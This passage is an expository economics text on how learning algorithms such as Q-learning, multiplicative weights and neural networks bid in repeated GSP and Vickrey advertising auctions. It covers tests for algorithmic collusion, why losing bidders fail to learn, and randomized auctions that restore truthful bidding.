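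Conjeaud and colleagues use "asynchronous" in a second sense, for agents that change their prices at different times. They find that this staggered timing makes collusion harder, especially for agents without memory. It doesn't arise in the GSP simulations because all agents bid and learn in every round.

### Starting values

The table needs starting values before the first auction. High values encourage exploration because each bid the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so untried bids look better. With low values, the first bid that does well gets the highest value in the table, and the agent keeps making it unless random exploration finds a better one.

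The same rule for setting starting estimates can be optimistic for one bidder and pessimistic for another. In their six-auction study, Decarolis and colleagues draw these estimates at random around each bidder's value per click, so they average 3, 2 and 1 in the running example. They also divide all rewards by the largest possible one, 5 × (3 − 0.2) = 14. Bidder 1 earns 7 a round at the competitive benchmark, which becomes 0.5 after the division and is worth 10 over all future rounds. Its starting estimates average only 3. Bidder 3 earns nothing at the benchmark but starts with estimates around 1. Its estimate for an untried bid is therefore higher than for any bid it has tried many times, even if the untried bid is above its value per click.

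Decarolis and colleagues also try a more informed start, which sets each cell to the discounted earnings its bid would bring if all rivals bid at random forever. The starting values then contain information about the auction before the agent's first bid. A cell's own starting value loses weight only when that cell is updated. With α = 0.1, it still makes up 35 percent of the estimate after ten updates, but less than a hundred-thousandth after 118.

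Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, show that this choice can change the outcome of a first-price auction. Q-learners that started with estimates above anything they could earn ended up with low, collusive-looking bids, while learners that started at zero and kept exploring reached the one-shot equilibrium. Starting values and the length of training also affect bids in GSP auctions. It is sensible to run the test from more than one starting point, as *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) did with optimistic and pessimistic Q-learners.

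### Multiplicative weights

A regret-minimizing learner has a more modest aim than maximizing its future earnings. It tries to do about as well as the best single bid it could have made in every round. Its regret after T rounds measures the shortfall:

> regret = (total payoff of the best fixed bid against the rivals' actual bids) − (total payoff of the bids it made)

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, call an agent regret-minimizing if its regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. They mainly use multiplicative weights, the standard algorithm of this kind, which Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, present in general form. Every bid starts with a weight of 1. In each round the agent picks a bid at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and then updates all the weights:

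> new weight of b = old weight of b · (1 + η · payoff that b would have earned)

The step size η is at most ½, and payoffs must be scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A close variant called Hedge multiplies each weight by e^(η · payoff) instead.

In the example round, bidder 2 has ten bids to choose from, because Kolumbus and Nisan don't allow bids above an agent's value. The seven bids from 0.8 to 2 would each have earned 2.8, so with η = 0.1 and payoffs divided by 10, their weights grow by a factor of 1.028. At 0.6, bidder 2 would have tied with bidder 3 and earned 1.4 on average, for a factor of 1.014. The weights on the bids 0.2 and 0.4 don't change. If the rivals kept bidding the same amounts for 100 rounds, bidder 2 would make one of the seven winning bids about 95 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent at the start. The truthful bid of 2 would be no more likely than any of the other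 six.

Arora and colleagues prove that the algorithm's expected regret with n options is at most ηT + (ln n)/η, whatever the rivals do. With ten bids and the best step size η for the length of the run, bidder 2 would earn on average at most 0.30 less per round than the best fixed bid over 10,000 rounds, or 0.03 less over a million.

The guarantee is calculated with the rivals' bids held fixed, so it doesn't account for how a different bid might have changed their later bids. Low regret doesn't ensure competitive bidding either. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that one could program regret-minimizing agents to follow an agreed schedule of bids and switch to a standard algorithm if anyone departs from it. Many of their results therefore concern a narrower class, mean-based learners, which rarely make a bid that has clearly done worse on average than another. Multiplicative weights belongs to this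 class.

The algorithm updates every weight, so it needs the same data as synchronous Q-learning. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) also groups no-regret learning with synchronous updating. Bichler and colleagues use a version called Exp3, which needs only the payoff from the bid it made. Exp3 divides that payoff by the probability with which it chose the bid, and records zero for every other bid. A payoff of 0.28 from a bid chosen with probability 0.1 therefore counts as 2.8, and over many rounds the estimates are right on average.

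### A network trained towards the best reply

The neural-network learner of Decarolis and colleagues takes everyone's last bids as input and scores each possible bid, and the agent makes the bid with the highest score. To train the network, the researchers calculate which bids would have earned the most against the rivals' last bids. They give those bids a target score of 1 and all others 0, and an optimizer adjusts the network's weights to bring its scores closer to these targets.

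In the example round, all eleven bids from 0.8 to 2.8 would get a target of 1. Unlike the balanced-bidding rule of Cary and colleagues, this training does not single out the bid that defines the competitive benchmark, so the researchers have not built in the result if the network reaches that benchmark.

The network has one hidden layer of 20 units and is far smaller than a Q-table. For five bidders with 25 possible bids each, it needs roughly a thousand parameters or fewer, while a Q-table needs 244 million cells. However, the network requires full information about the auction and gives no weight to the future.

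| Learner | What it tries to maximize | What it must observe | Rounds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with memory, synchronous | Discounted earnings over all rounds | Everyone's bids, clicks and auction rules | 15 million |
| Q-learning with memory, asynchronous | Discounted earnings over all rounds | Own reward and everyone's last bids | 1.5 to 15 million |
| Q-learning without memory, asynchronous | Discounted earnings, with no view of rivals' responses | Own reward | 0.5 to 1 million |
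| Multiplicative weights | Earnings compared with the best fixed bid | What every bid would have earned | 50,000 to 5 million |
| Exp3 | Earnings compared with the best fixed bid | Own reward | 500,000 |
| Neural network | Earnings in the current auction | Everyone's last bids, clicks and auction rules | 100,000 |

The last column gives the simulation lengths that researchers chose, so it is only a rough guide to how long each method needs. Running millions of rounds is easy on a computer, but an advertiser would lose money by bidding at random in that many live auctions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system for Alibaba's search ads that dealt with this problem by training in a simulator built from auction logs. The simulator processed 200 billion auctions in about two hours. The system also adjusted one bidding parameter each hour instead of choosing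 every bid separately.

### Choices that can decide the result in advance

Some choices of learning agent rule out certain explanations for low bids. The neural network's objective includes only the current auction, so the threat of later punishment cannot explain its low bids. A test that used only such learners could not find collusion based on retaliation, even if agents whose objective included future auctions would learn it.

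Comparing patient and impatient Q-learners can be misleading as a test for retaliation. When Bichler and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.25, their agents' bids moved closer to the one-shot equilibrium, even though the agents had no memory and so could not have retaliated. The discount factor also changes the size of the agents' value estimates and how quickly they adjust, so its effect on bids does not by itself show that agents have learned to avoid retaliation.

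Changing the type of learner can reverse a finding. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) compared revenue in first-price and second-price auctions. The two formats earned almost the same revenue with Q-learners in the basic setting. Second-price auctions earned more than first-price auctions with contextual bandits, which learn the reward from each option in different circumstances, but less with budget-pacing bidders.

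*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) compared a Q-learner with a language-model agent trained by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The Q-learner colluded under the paper's test, but the language-model agent did so at none of the 48 points tested. The paper attributes this partly to how the agent represented the past, which did not clearly distinguish the case where only its rival had cut the price. The agent would need that distinction to punish the rival. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) rules out collusion for an entire class of learners. A finding that AI bidders collude, or that they compete, therefore needs support from more than one kind of learner.

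### What a report of such a test must state

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* is a good model. It lists the learning settings, the number of runs and the number of rounds for its experiments, and saves the settings with each completed run. For a GSP test, a reader needs at least the following:

- The bid grid, including the lowest and highest bids, the step between them, and whether agents may bid above their values. Decarolis and colleagues run the three-bidder example with 15 bids in one study and 29 in another.
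- The tie rule. Their six-auction study breaks ties by the bidders' labels in its theory section but at random in its simulations. If all three bidders in the example bid 0.2, random ties leave bidder 1 worse off than at the competitive benchmark, but under the label rule it always gets the upper slot and earns 14. The report should also say how an agent chooses between bids with equal estimates.
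- The starting values, and whether other starting values lead to the same result.
- The learning rule, with its memory, learning rate, discount factor and exploration schedule. For synchronous updating, this includes the future state that the agent assigns to bids it did not make.
- The number of rounds and, for learners with a table, how often they updated its least-used cells.
- The number of independent runs and how much their results differ. Fifteen million rounds in one run still give only one observation of where the agents settle. Decarolis and colleagues use 50 runs per experiment, and Bichler and colleagues use 100 when bidders' values are fixed.
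- The test of convergence, and what happened to runs that failed it. In their 15-bid experiments, Decarolis and colleagues require each agent's preferred bid in every state to stay the same for 100,000 rounds, or for 1,000 if the agent has no memory, and they leave out the few runs that never settled. Once exploration has almost stopped, agents no longer visit most states, so their preferred bids there cannot change. The report should therefore also say whether any agent could still gain by changing its final bid.

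## The control test: do agents learn the truth in a Vickrey auction?

The simplest control for a GSP test is a single-item Vickrey auction, where the bidder has no cheaper slot to drop to. Researchers have run this control with Q-learning and multiplicative weights, with conflicting results. The Q-learners bid the maximum allowed, while the multiplicative-weights agents left the seller with about half the revenue that truthful bidding would bring.

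### Q-learners with equal values

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, two Q-learners compete for an item worth 1 to each of them. They can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Both are asynchronous learners without memory, with a discount factor of 0.99 and optimistic starting estimates. At first they bid at random in 2.5 percent of auctions, a share that halves about every 3,500 auctions. The researchers ran each auction format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run.

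The highest permitted bid, 0.95, is just below the bidders' value, so it is the closest they can get to bidding truthfully. If both bid 0.95, they tie, and each earns 0.025 per auction on average. This is the only one-shot equilibrium of the Vickrey auction on this grid. In a first-price auction, both bidding 0.95 is also an equilibrium, and Bichler and colleagues point out that both bidding 0.90 is another.

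In the Vickrey auction, the agents settled on bids of 0.95. In the first-price auction, they bid far less, and revenue averaged 0.24, with a wide spread between runs. Runs of 10 million and 100 million auctions gave nearly the same results.

The theory of repeated games does not predict this difference. Patient bidders could collude in a Vickrey auction by taking turns, with one bidding 0.95 and the other 0.05, so that the winner pays 0.05. A bidder who bid high out of turn could at best tie at 0.95 and gain 0.025. A discount factor of about 0.03 is enough to deter that, while taking turns in a first-price auction requires about 0.6. If these agents were colluding through threats, they should find it easier in the Vickrey auction. But agents without memory can't keep to a schedule or punish anyone, so the explanation has to come from how they learn.

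### Outbidding a rival by one step

Suppose both agents bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One then tries 0.60 and wins every auction. In a first-price auction it now earns 0.40, but it would earn 0.65 by bidding 0.35, one step above its rival. As it explores, it learns to lower its bid. In a Vickrey auction it earns 0.70 at 0.60 and would earn the same at 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to lower its bid. The losing agent tries other bids until it wins again. The two agents' bids tend to converge at a lower level in the first-price auction than in the Vickrey auction.

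If both agents come to bid 0.35 in the first-price auction, each earns 0.325 on average, less than it earned when both bid 0.30. Each agent's estimate for 0.30 still reflects that earlier time, so sooner or later both try 0.30 again and find that it earns more. Their bids therefore move up and down among low levels. In one run, the agents bid at random in 0.1 percent of auctions throughout. Over 100 million first-price auctions they moved between several pairs of low bids, while in the Vickrey auction they bid 0.95 most of the time.

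The researchers tested this explanation against three others, one of which is that a dominant strategy is easier to learn. To test it, they charged the winner a weighted average of its own bid and the losing bid, which leaves no dominant strategy. The agents still always reached the competitive outcome when the price was close to the losing bid, but they did so less often as the price moved towards the winner's own bid. This is encouraging for tests of GSP, which also has no dominant strategy.

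Another explanation is that a first-price bidder has fewer profitable bids to discover. From a tie at 0.35, any higher bid increases the bidder's profit in a Vickrey auction, but only bids up to 0.65 do so in a first-price auction. The researchers limited exploration to one step up or down, which removes most of this difference, and the results hardly changed. The last possibility is that Vickrey bidders could sustain low bids but never find them. But when the agents started out favoring bids of 0.40 and explored enough to move away from them, the Vickrey bids rose to the competitive level while the first-price bids stayed low.

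A further experiment gave the agents an artificial preference for low bids by having them sometimes choose the lowest bid whose estimated value was close to the best bid's. Their bids then tended to end up below the competitive level in both formats. This supports the idea that a downward pull keeps first-price bids low, though the researchers present their account of the process as an intuition and not a proof. It also means that Q-learners do not bid truthfully in a Vickrey auction under every exploration rule.

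The downward pull doesn't take bids all the way to 0.05. While both agents are still bidding at random, a bid of 0.05 hardly ever wins, so their estimate of its value drops before they can coordinate on it. Adding bids between −0.3 and 0, which let an agent sit out, made a bid of 0.05 win more often during the random phase, and the agents then coordinated on it more often.

Adding a third competing bid changed the first-price results, but Vickrey bids stayed at the one-shot equilibrium whether the extra bid came from another learner or was drawn at random between 0 and 1. With three learners, low first-price bids were harder to sustain at a discount factor of 0.99 but returned at 0.999. With two learners and a random bid, most first-price bids ended up around 0.60 or 0.65, although 0.50 would have been more profitable for the learners.

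### Telling bidders the lowest winning bid

When Google moved its display-ad auctions to first-price rules in 2019, it began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won, which is enough information for synchronous updating. In 500 simulations with synchronous agents, first-price bids rose almost to the competitive level, mostly to around 0.90.

As with the two firms choosing between a high and a low price, synchronous updating keeps the agents from going back. Once both have raised their bids from 0.30 to 0.35, their estimates for 0.30 fall. The researchers warn that the same information could have the opposite effect on agents with memory, which might use it to monitor each other and take turns winning, but they did not test this.

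Q-learning agents appear to learn truthful bidding in the Vickrey auction, but this result covers only bidders who value the item equally. The researchers named unequal values as the most interesting open question. Advertisers rarely value a click equally, and in the running example bidder 3 should never win a slot.

### A bidder that always loses

Kolumbus and Nisan simulated the Vickrey auction with two multiplicative-weights agents that value the item at 1 and 0.5. If both bid truthfully, the higher-value agent would win and pay 0.50. It did win almost every auction, but it paid only about 0.27 on average. Three other regret-minimizing algorithms, Hedge and two versions of follow the perturbed leader, gave average prices between 0.26 and 0.27. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to each bid's past earnings and picks the bid with the highest total.

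Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens whenever two such agents have different values. The argument is easy to follow on a grid with steps of 0.1, where bidder 2 can bid from 0 to 0.5 and bidder 1 from 0 to 1:

1. Bidder 2's truthful bid of 0.5 never does worse than its other five bids, so its weight grows at least as fast as theirs. Bidder 2 therefore always bids 0.5 with a probability of at least one in six.
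2. Whenever bidder 2 bids 0.5, bidder 1 would earn 0.5 by bidding 0.6 or more, but nothing by bidding 0.4 or less, and only 0.25 on average from a tie. Bidder 1's bids of 0.5 or less keep losing weight relative to the higher ones. They become rare so quickly that the expected number of times bidder 1 makes one is limited, however long the auctions go on.
3. In all other auctions, bidder 1 bids at least 0.6. Every bid that bidder 2 could have made then loses and earns zero. A payoff of zero multiplies a weight by 1, so none of bidder 2's weights change.
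4. Bidder 2 learns only from the few early auctions in which bidder 1 bids low. If bidder 1 bids 0.2, for example, then bidder 2's bids of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would each have earned 0.3, and with a step size of 0.1 their weights grow by 3 percent. After a limited number of such updates, every bid from 0 to 0.5 still has some probability, and it keeps it.

If bidder 2 spread its bids evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average price would be 0.25. The early auctions add some weight to its higher bids, which raises the average to 0.27. Bidder 1's bids above 0.5 all earn the same, so it spreads them evenly between 0.5 and 1.

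Both agents minimize regret. Bidder 2 earns nothing, but no fixed bid up to its value would have earned more. Each pair of bids they end up making, with bidder 1 above 0.5 and bidder 2 anywhere below, is also a one-shot equilibrium. The seller loses almost half its revenue without any collusion, because bidder 2 gains nothing from the low price and no threat keeps its bid low.

Q-learning does not prevent this problem. If a Q-learner without memory loses every auction, each update moves the estimate for the bid it made towards the same target, a payoff of zero plus its discounted highest estimate. After enough updates, its estimates no longer show which bid is best.

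The problem also affects the VCG control with several slots. In the running example, VCG revenue is 3 times bidder 2's bid plus 4 times bidder 3's, or 10 when both bid truthfully. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 bid truthfully, but bidder 3 has learned nothing and spreads its bids evenly over 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Its bids average 0.6, so average revenue falls to 8.4. A researcher looking only at revenue might suspect collusion, so it is better to record each bidder's bids separately.

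### Why a user might mislead its own agent

Advertisers usually enter a value into bidding software instead of bidding themselves. Because the losing agent bids too low, an advertiser can sometimes gain by entering a false value. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, one advertiser values the item at 0.4 and a rival values it at 0.5. If both enter their true values, the first advertiser always loses and earns nothing.

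Suppose the first user enters 1 instead. That user's agent becomes the high bidder and wins almost every auction, while the rival's agent bids about 0.27 on average. The first user earns about 0.13 each time. In simulations of 50,000 auctions, entering even higher values increased the gain. An agent with a very high value almost never bids below 0.5, so the rival's agent gets fewer of the early wins that would push its bids up.

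The Vickrey auction is still incentive compatible in any single round, but the value a user enters also affects what the rival's agent learns over many rounds. The outcome is also inefficient because the item goes to the user who values it less.

This trick has limits. When the winning agent's reported value is very high, the average price is about half the value the losing user reported, so if the rival had entered more than 0.8, the first user would pay more than 0.4 on average and lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria in this game of choosing what to report, but they can't say which one users would reach or what the seller would earn.

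In first-price auctions, the same kind of agent gives users no such incentive. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based agents settle into a stable pattern of bids, the higher-value bidder almost always wins and pays close to the lower value, here 0.5. Truthful bidding in a Vickrey auction would produce the same outcome, so users do best by telling their agents the truth. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the result to auctions with a reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept.

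### The same agents in a small GSP auction

Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated a GSP auction with the same two agents, whose values were 1 and 0.5 per click. The upper slot received 1 click and the lower slot 0.5. The bids looked much as they had in the Vickrey auction, with each agent's spread over a range. The ranges overlapped slightly, around 0.4, but the bids moved together, so the higher-value bidder still almost always got the upper slot.

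Bidder 2 wins a slot in this auction but has the same difficulty learning what to bid. With no third bidder, it gets the lower slot for free and earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 whatever it bids, as long as bidder 1 bids more. Its bid affects only the price bidder 1 pays.

Low bids are harder to interpret in GSP than in the Vickrey auction. At the competitive benchmark, bidder 2 would bid 0.5 − ½ × (0.5 − 0) = 0.25, half its value, so a price well below 0.5 would be consistent with ordinary competition. The simulation shows that outbid agents are indifferent in GSP too, but it can't show whether agents in larger GSP auctions collude.

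### Why the tests disagree

A third set of results is more favorable to the Vickrey auction than Kolumbus and Nisan's. In *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) studied mean-based learners whose values change at random from one auction to the next. After a long initial phase in which they all bid at random, the learners learn to bid truthfully in the Vickrey auction and reach the one-shot equilibrium in the first-price auction. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, converged similarly in their experiments.

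| Study | Bidders' values | Learners | Vickrey auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* | 1 and 1, fixed | Q-learning, asynchronous | Price 0.95, the highest allowed | Average price 0.24 |
| Kolumbus and Nisan | 1 and 0.5, fixed | Multiplicative weights | Average price 0.27, well below 0.50 | Price close to 0.50 |
| Feng and colleagues | Redrawn every round | Mean-based, after a long random phase | Truthful bids | One-shot equilibrium |
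| Bichler and colleagues | 1 and 1, fixed | Exp3 and Thompson sampling | One-shot equilibrium | One-shot equilibrium |

The Vickrey results differ mainly in whether the same bidder always loses. In the tests with equal values, a bidder that keeps losing can match its rival at 0.95 and earn 0.025 on average, so it has a reason to raise its bid. The researchers kept the highest bid below 1 partly to ensure this. With unequal values, a bidder whose value is 0.5 can't profit when its rival bids above 0.5. The good Vickrey results with equal values therefore don't contradict Kolumbus and Nisan, because a losing bidder in those auctions always has a profitable bid available.

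A long random phase helps because it gives the weaker bidder many chances to win. Suppose bidder 2 values the item at 0.5 and its rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bid of 0.5 then earns 0.125 per auction on average, and a bid of 0.4 earns 0.120. With Hedge and a step size of 0.01, the weight on 0.5 grows to about 1.6 times the weight on 0.4 after 10,000 such auctions, and to almost 150 times after 100,000. After the random phase, bidder 2 may lose every auction, but its weights don't change.

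Redrawing the values has a similar effect that never stops. Whatever a bidder's current value is, its rival will sometimes draw a lower one, and the bidder then learns that a truthful bid would have won at a profit. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) conclude that the main question is whether the bidders' ranking stays the same over time. They consider fixed values realistic for online ads over a day or a week, which can include a very large number of auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller losses in real ad auctions than in their simulations, because many advertisers with varying values take part, but they think it is far from clear that the losses are small.

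Learning speed matters too. Aggarwal and colleagues show that with multiplicative weights, the number of auctions in which the stronger bidder still bids low is roughly proportional to 1/η₁, where η₁ is its step size. Each of these auctions moves the weaker bidder's weights by an amount proportional to its own step size, η₂. The total effect on the weaker bidder is therefore roughly

> η₂ × (1/η₁) = η₂ / η₁

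If both agents use the same step size, this ratio is 1 however long the run is, so more training doesn't help. If the weaker bidder's step size keeps growing relative to the stronger bidder's as the runs get longer, the weaker bidder learns to bid truthfully. The result applies to almost every truthful auction that picks the winner without randomness. Adding a reserve price doesn't fix the revenue problem either, because both bidders' values will sometimes be above the reserve.

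The first-price results differ for other reasons. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low bids of the original Q-learners, but most of the other algorithms they tested reached the one-shot equilibrium. A Q-learner facing an Exp3 agent also reached it, but took longer. So did Thompson sampling, which picks bids according to random guesses about how much each one earns. The main exception was UCB1, which favors bids it has rarely tried. Two UCB1 agents kept prices low, as the original Q-learners had. Bichler and colleagues argue that an algorithm that simply fails to learn the first-price equilibrium will look collusive, because any such failure lowers revenue.

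They also consider what the agents are trying to maximize. Many firms that bid on behalf of advertisers aim for a high return on investment, (value − price) / price, instead of a high profit. Truthful bidding is still an optimal policy for such an agent in a Vickrey auction. But with these agents, a first-price auction earns less revenue than a Vickrey auction in equilibrium, so a seller could lose money by switching from Vickrey to first-price even if nobody colluded. If agents instead maximize value divided by price, the ratio is positive however high the price, so without budgets it is an equilibrium for all of them to make the highest bid allowed. The Vickrey auction therefore works as a control only if truthful bidding serves the agent's objective.

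### Randomized auctions that teach the losing bidder

If the weaker bidder never learns because it has no chance of winning, the seller can give it a chance. Aggarwal and colleagues propose doing this by adding a small amount of randomness to the Vickrey auction. Many bids can be equally good in a Vickrey auction, but the random part must make a truthful bid strictly better than any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

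One auction with this property picks one of the two bidders at random, regardless of their bids, and sells it the item with a probability equal to its bid. This amounts to offering the chosen bidder a random price between 0 and 1 and selling if its bid is at least that high. A bidder that values the item at 0.5 earns 0.0625 on average by bidding 0.5, but only 0.0600 by bidding either 0.4 or 0.6. The difference is tiny, but it exists in every round, including those the bidder would have lost in the Vickrey auction.

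The seller can run this auction in a small share of rounds and a Vickrey auction in the rest. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based regret-minimizing agents then learn to bid truthfully if the run is long enough, whatever their step sizes. The longer the run, the smaller the share of these random sales can be. Each agent learns to bid the value its user entered, regardless of what other users entered, so a user has almost nothing to gain from entering a false value.

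Random sales cost the seller money because the item sometimes goes to the weaker bidder or to nobody. Using more of them helps the agents learn faster but costs more once they have learned. If the seller uses the same mixture throughout, its total loss compared with truthful Vickrey bidding grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of auctions. If it starts with only random sales and switches to a pure Vickrey auction at a preset time, the loss grows roughly as √T. In a run 16 times as long, the loss is about 8 times as large with the constant mixture and 4 times as large with the switch, but 16 times as large in an ordinary Vickrey auction with a permanent loser. Aggarwal and colleagues prove all this for single-item auctions, so it is still to be shown whether random sales would work as well on a page with several slots.

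## What learning agents bid in the GSP auction

On a page with several slots, most bidders win something, so fewer of them are in the position of the permanent loser in a Vickrey auction. Decarolis and colleagues tested what learning agents bid on such pages in six GSP auctions with two to five bidders. In the main experiments every advertiser bids independently. (Others add a bidder that bids at random, let two advertisers share an agency, or give one bidder better information.)

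The Q-learners remember everyone's last bids, update only the estimate for the bid they made, and use a discount factor of 0.95. They ran 50 times in each auction, for 1.5 million rounds per run. The small neural network trained towards the best reply ran for 100,000 rounds. A run counts as efficient if the final bids are in the same order as the values.

### Revenue against the competitive benchmark

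The six auctions include the running example, here with 29 permitted bids in steps of 0.1, and the auction with values 100, 90, 60 and 30, in which the top bidder had a reason to bid below its value. The percentages are the share of runs that were efficient and the share that ended in a one-shot equilibrium.

| Values per click | Clicks | Benchmark revenue | Q-learners | Efficient / equilibrium | Neural learners | Efficient / equilibrium |
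|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.30 | 100% / 100% | 2.07 | 100% / 100% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 5, 2 | 10 | 9.15 | 98% / 100% | 10.46 | 100% / 100% |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 20, 10, 5, 2 | 96 | 98.06 | 93% / 87.5% | 90.82 | 98% / 100% |
| 100, 90, 60, 30 | 4, 2, 1 | 390 | 403.6 | 80% / 55% | 344.3 | 96% / 100% |
| 15, 10, 5 | 100, 3, 1 | 990 | 884.7 | 100% / 100% | 827.2 | 100% / 100% |
| 16, 15, 14 | 3, 2, 1 | 43 | 52.36 | 40% / 0% | 37.59 | 86% / 94% |

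The auction with one slot is a Vickrey auction. It extends *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, whose Q-learners all had equal values, to bidders with unequal values. Bidder 2 values a click at 1 but bids 0.65 on average, so the winner pays about two-thirds of the truthful price. Kolumbus and Nisan found a similar shortfall with multiplicative weights. Both shortfalls probably occur because a losing bidder gets too little feedback to learn from.

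In the four larger auctions, the neural learners generated 5 to 16 percent less revenue than the benchmark. Almost all of their runs ended in equilibrium, but in equilibria where bidders pay less than in the benchmark. In the four-bidder auction, most of the shortfall arises because bidder 2 bids 59.5 on average instead of 67.5, which lowers the price of all 4 clicks in the top slot.

Training doesn't push bidder 2 towards 67.5, because any bid between bidder 3's and bidder 1's gets the same target score. The average bids are roughly what agents would reach by choosing arbitrarily among equally good bids. Bidder 2's 59.5 is close to 60.7, the midpoint between its neighbors' bids of 42.6 and 78.7. Bidder 3's 42.6 is close to 41.7, the midpoint between 23.9 and 59.5.

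In the two smallest auctions, the neural learners earned the seller slightly more than the benchmark, but the difference was not statistically clear. The bidder without a slot bid 1.04 and 1.08, slightly above its value of 1. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that with so few slots the network doesn't explore enough of the possible bids. A simpler explanation is that the scoring rule gives every losing bid the same score. If bidder 2 bids 1.6 in the running example, bidder 3 earns zero with any bid from 0.2 to 1.5, so a bid of 1.3 scores the same as a bid of 1. Overbidding doesn't reduce bidder 3's earnings as long as it keeps losing, but it raises the price bidder 2 pays.

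### Longer training and better starting values

Q-learners earned the seller more than the benchmark in three auctions, the same three in which some runs failed to reach equilibrium. The likely reason is that the agents had not finished learning.

In the four-bidder auction, each agent chooses among 17 bids, which gives 17⁴ states and a table of 1.42 million cells. But exploration fades so fast in these runs that an agent bids at random only about 100,000 times. The starting estimates are also too high, because the researchers scale down the rewards but not these estimates. Bidder 1's estimates start near 100, while earning its benchmark profit in every round forever would be worth about 8 on the same scale. Each update draws on other estimates that are just as inflated, so the estimates take a very long time to fall.

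Decarolis and colleagues reran the experiments with 15 million rounds and more exploration. In the four-bidder auction, the share of efficient runs rose from 80 to 100 percent and the share in equilibrium from 55 to 100 percent. Revenue fell from 403.6 to 352.7, close to the neural learners' 344.3. The extra revenue in the short runs had come from agents that were still bidding badly.

They also tried the informed start, which assumes rivals that bid at random, and, in the longer runs, a purely random start.

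| Values per click | Benchmark | 1.5m rounds, usual start | 1.5m, informed start | 15m, usual start | 15m, informed start | 15m, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.56 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 9.15 | 8.99 | 9.74 | 9.81 | 10.07 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 96 | 98.06 | 89.67 | 92.10 | 90.78 | 92.15 |
| 100, 90, 60, 30 | 390 | 403.6 | 370.3 | 352.7 | 355.0 | 353.3 |
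| 15, 10, 5 | 990 | 884.7 | 857.3 | 802.9 | 818.5 | 874.2 |
| 16, 15, 14 | 43 | 52.36 | 39.63 | 41.33 | 39.56 | 42.20 |

With the informed start, every run of all six auctions was efficient after only 1.5 million rounds, and every run reached equilibrium except in the auction with values 16, 15 and 14. The starting estimates in the running example show why. Against two rivals that bid at random between 0.2 and 3, the best bids for bidders 1, 2 and 3 are about 2.4, 1.7 and 0.9. The agents' favorite bids are therefore in the efficient order before the first auction, and would produce revenue of about 10.3, close to the benchmark. Learning then lowers the bids to 2.37, 1.49 and 0.78, for revenue of 8.99.

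Decarolis and colleagues take these results to show that better-informed algorithms generally improve efficiency and benefit advertisers but hurt the seller. The claim about efficiency is well supported. But calculating the informed start requires knowing the auction rules and the number of clicks in each slot, so an advertiser who used it would already have done part of the agent's work.

After 15 million rounds, the starting values matter much less. Revenue in the four-bidder auction is between 352 and 355 whichever starting values the agents had. The main exception is a bidder whose own bid hardly affects what it earns. The lowest bidder in the five-bidder auction values clicks at 1 and bids 1.36 on average after a random start, compared with 0.90 after the usual start. The difference persists because losing gives this bidder no feedback that would correct it.

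Longer training raised revenue in the two smallest auctions. In the single-slot auction, the losing bidder's average bid rose from 0.65 to 0.81. A long random phase also helped the weaker bidder in other Vickrey tests. The increase is less clear in the running example. With the usual start, revenue rose from 9.15 to 9.74, but the average bids of bidders 2 and 3 fell slightly. The informed start gives better evidence, because revenue rose from 8.99 to 9.81 and both bids rose too.

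Such mismatches between bids and revenue arise because bids change within a run, which averages don't show. In the long four-bidder runs, revenue was 352.7, but it would have been 374.5 if the agents had made their average bids in every round. Bidders 1 and 2 bid only about 6 apart on average, so they may often have traded places, which lowers the price of the top slot. If so, a run that counts as efficient can still include many rounds in which the wrong bidder wins the top slot.

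With 15 million rounds and the usual start, average revenue is below the benchmark in all six auctions, but the gap is statistically clear in only three: those with values 2 and 1; 100, 90, 60 and 30; and 15, 10 and 5. In the running example, the 95 percent interval runs from 9.16 to 10.33, so these Q-learners may just be competing. Decarolis and colleagues add that real advertisers are unlikely to have time to try every combination many times. The short runs, including those in which the seller earns more than the benchmark, may therefore be more realistic for a seller facing poorly prepared agents.

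### An auction the Q-learners failed to learn

When the values are 16, 15 and 14, revenue with Q-learners is 52.36, which is 22 percent above the benchmark. No run ended in equilibrium, and the bids were in the right order in only 40 percent of runs, so the high revenue doesn't necessarily reflect fierce competition.

There are three slots for three bidders, so the lowest bidder always gets one click for free. At the agents' average bids of 11.7, 10.6 and 10.3, bidder 2 pays 10.3 for each of 2 clicks and earns 2 × (15 − 10.3) = 9.4. If it bid less than bidder 3, it would get one click for free and earn 15. Bidder 2 does at least as well in the second slot only if bidder 3 bids no more than 7.5. Whichever bidder holds the second slot, the lowest bid can't be above 8 in equilibrium, so the agents were paying too much for that slot.

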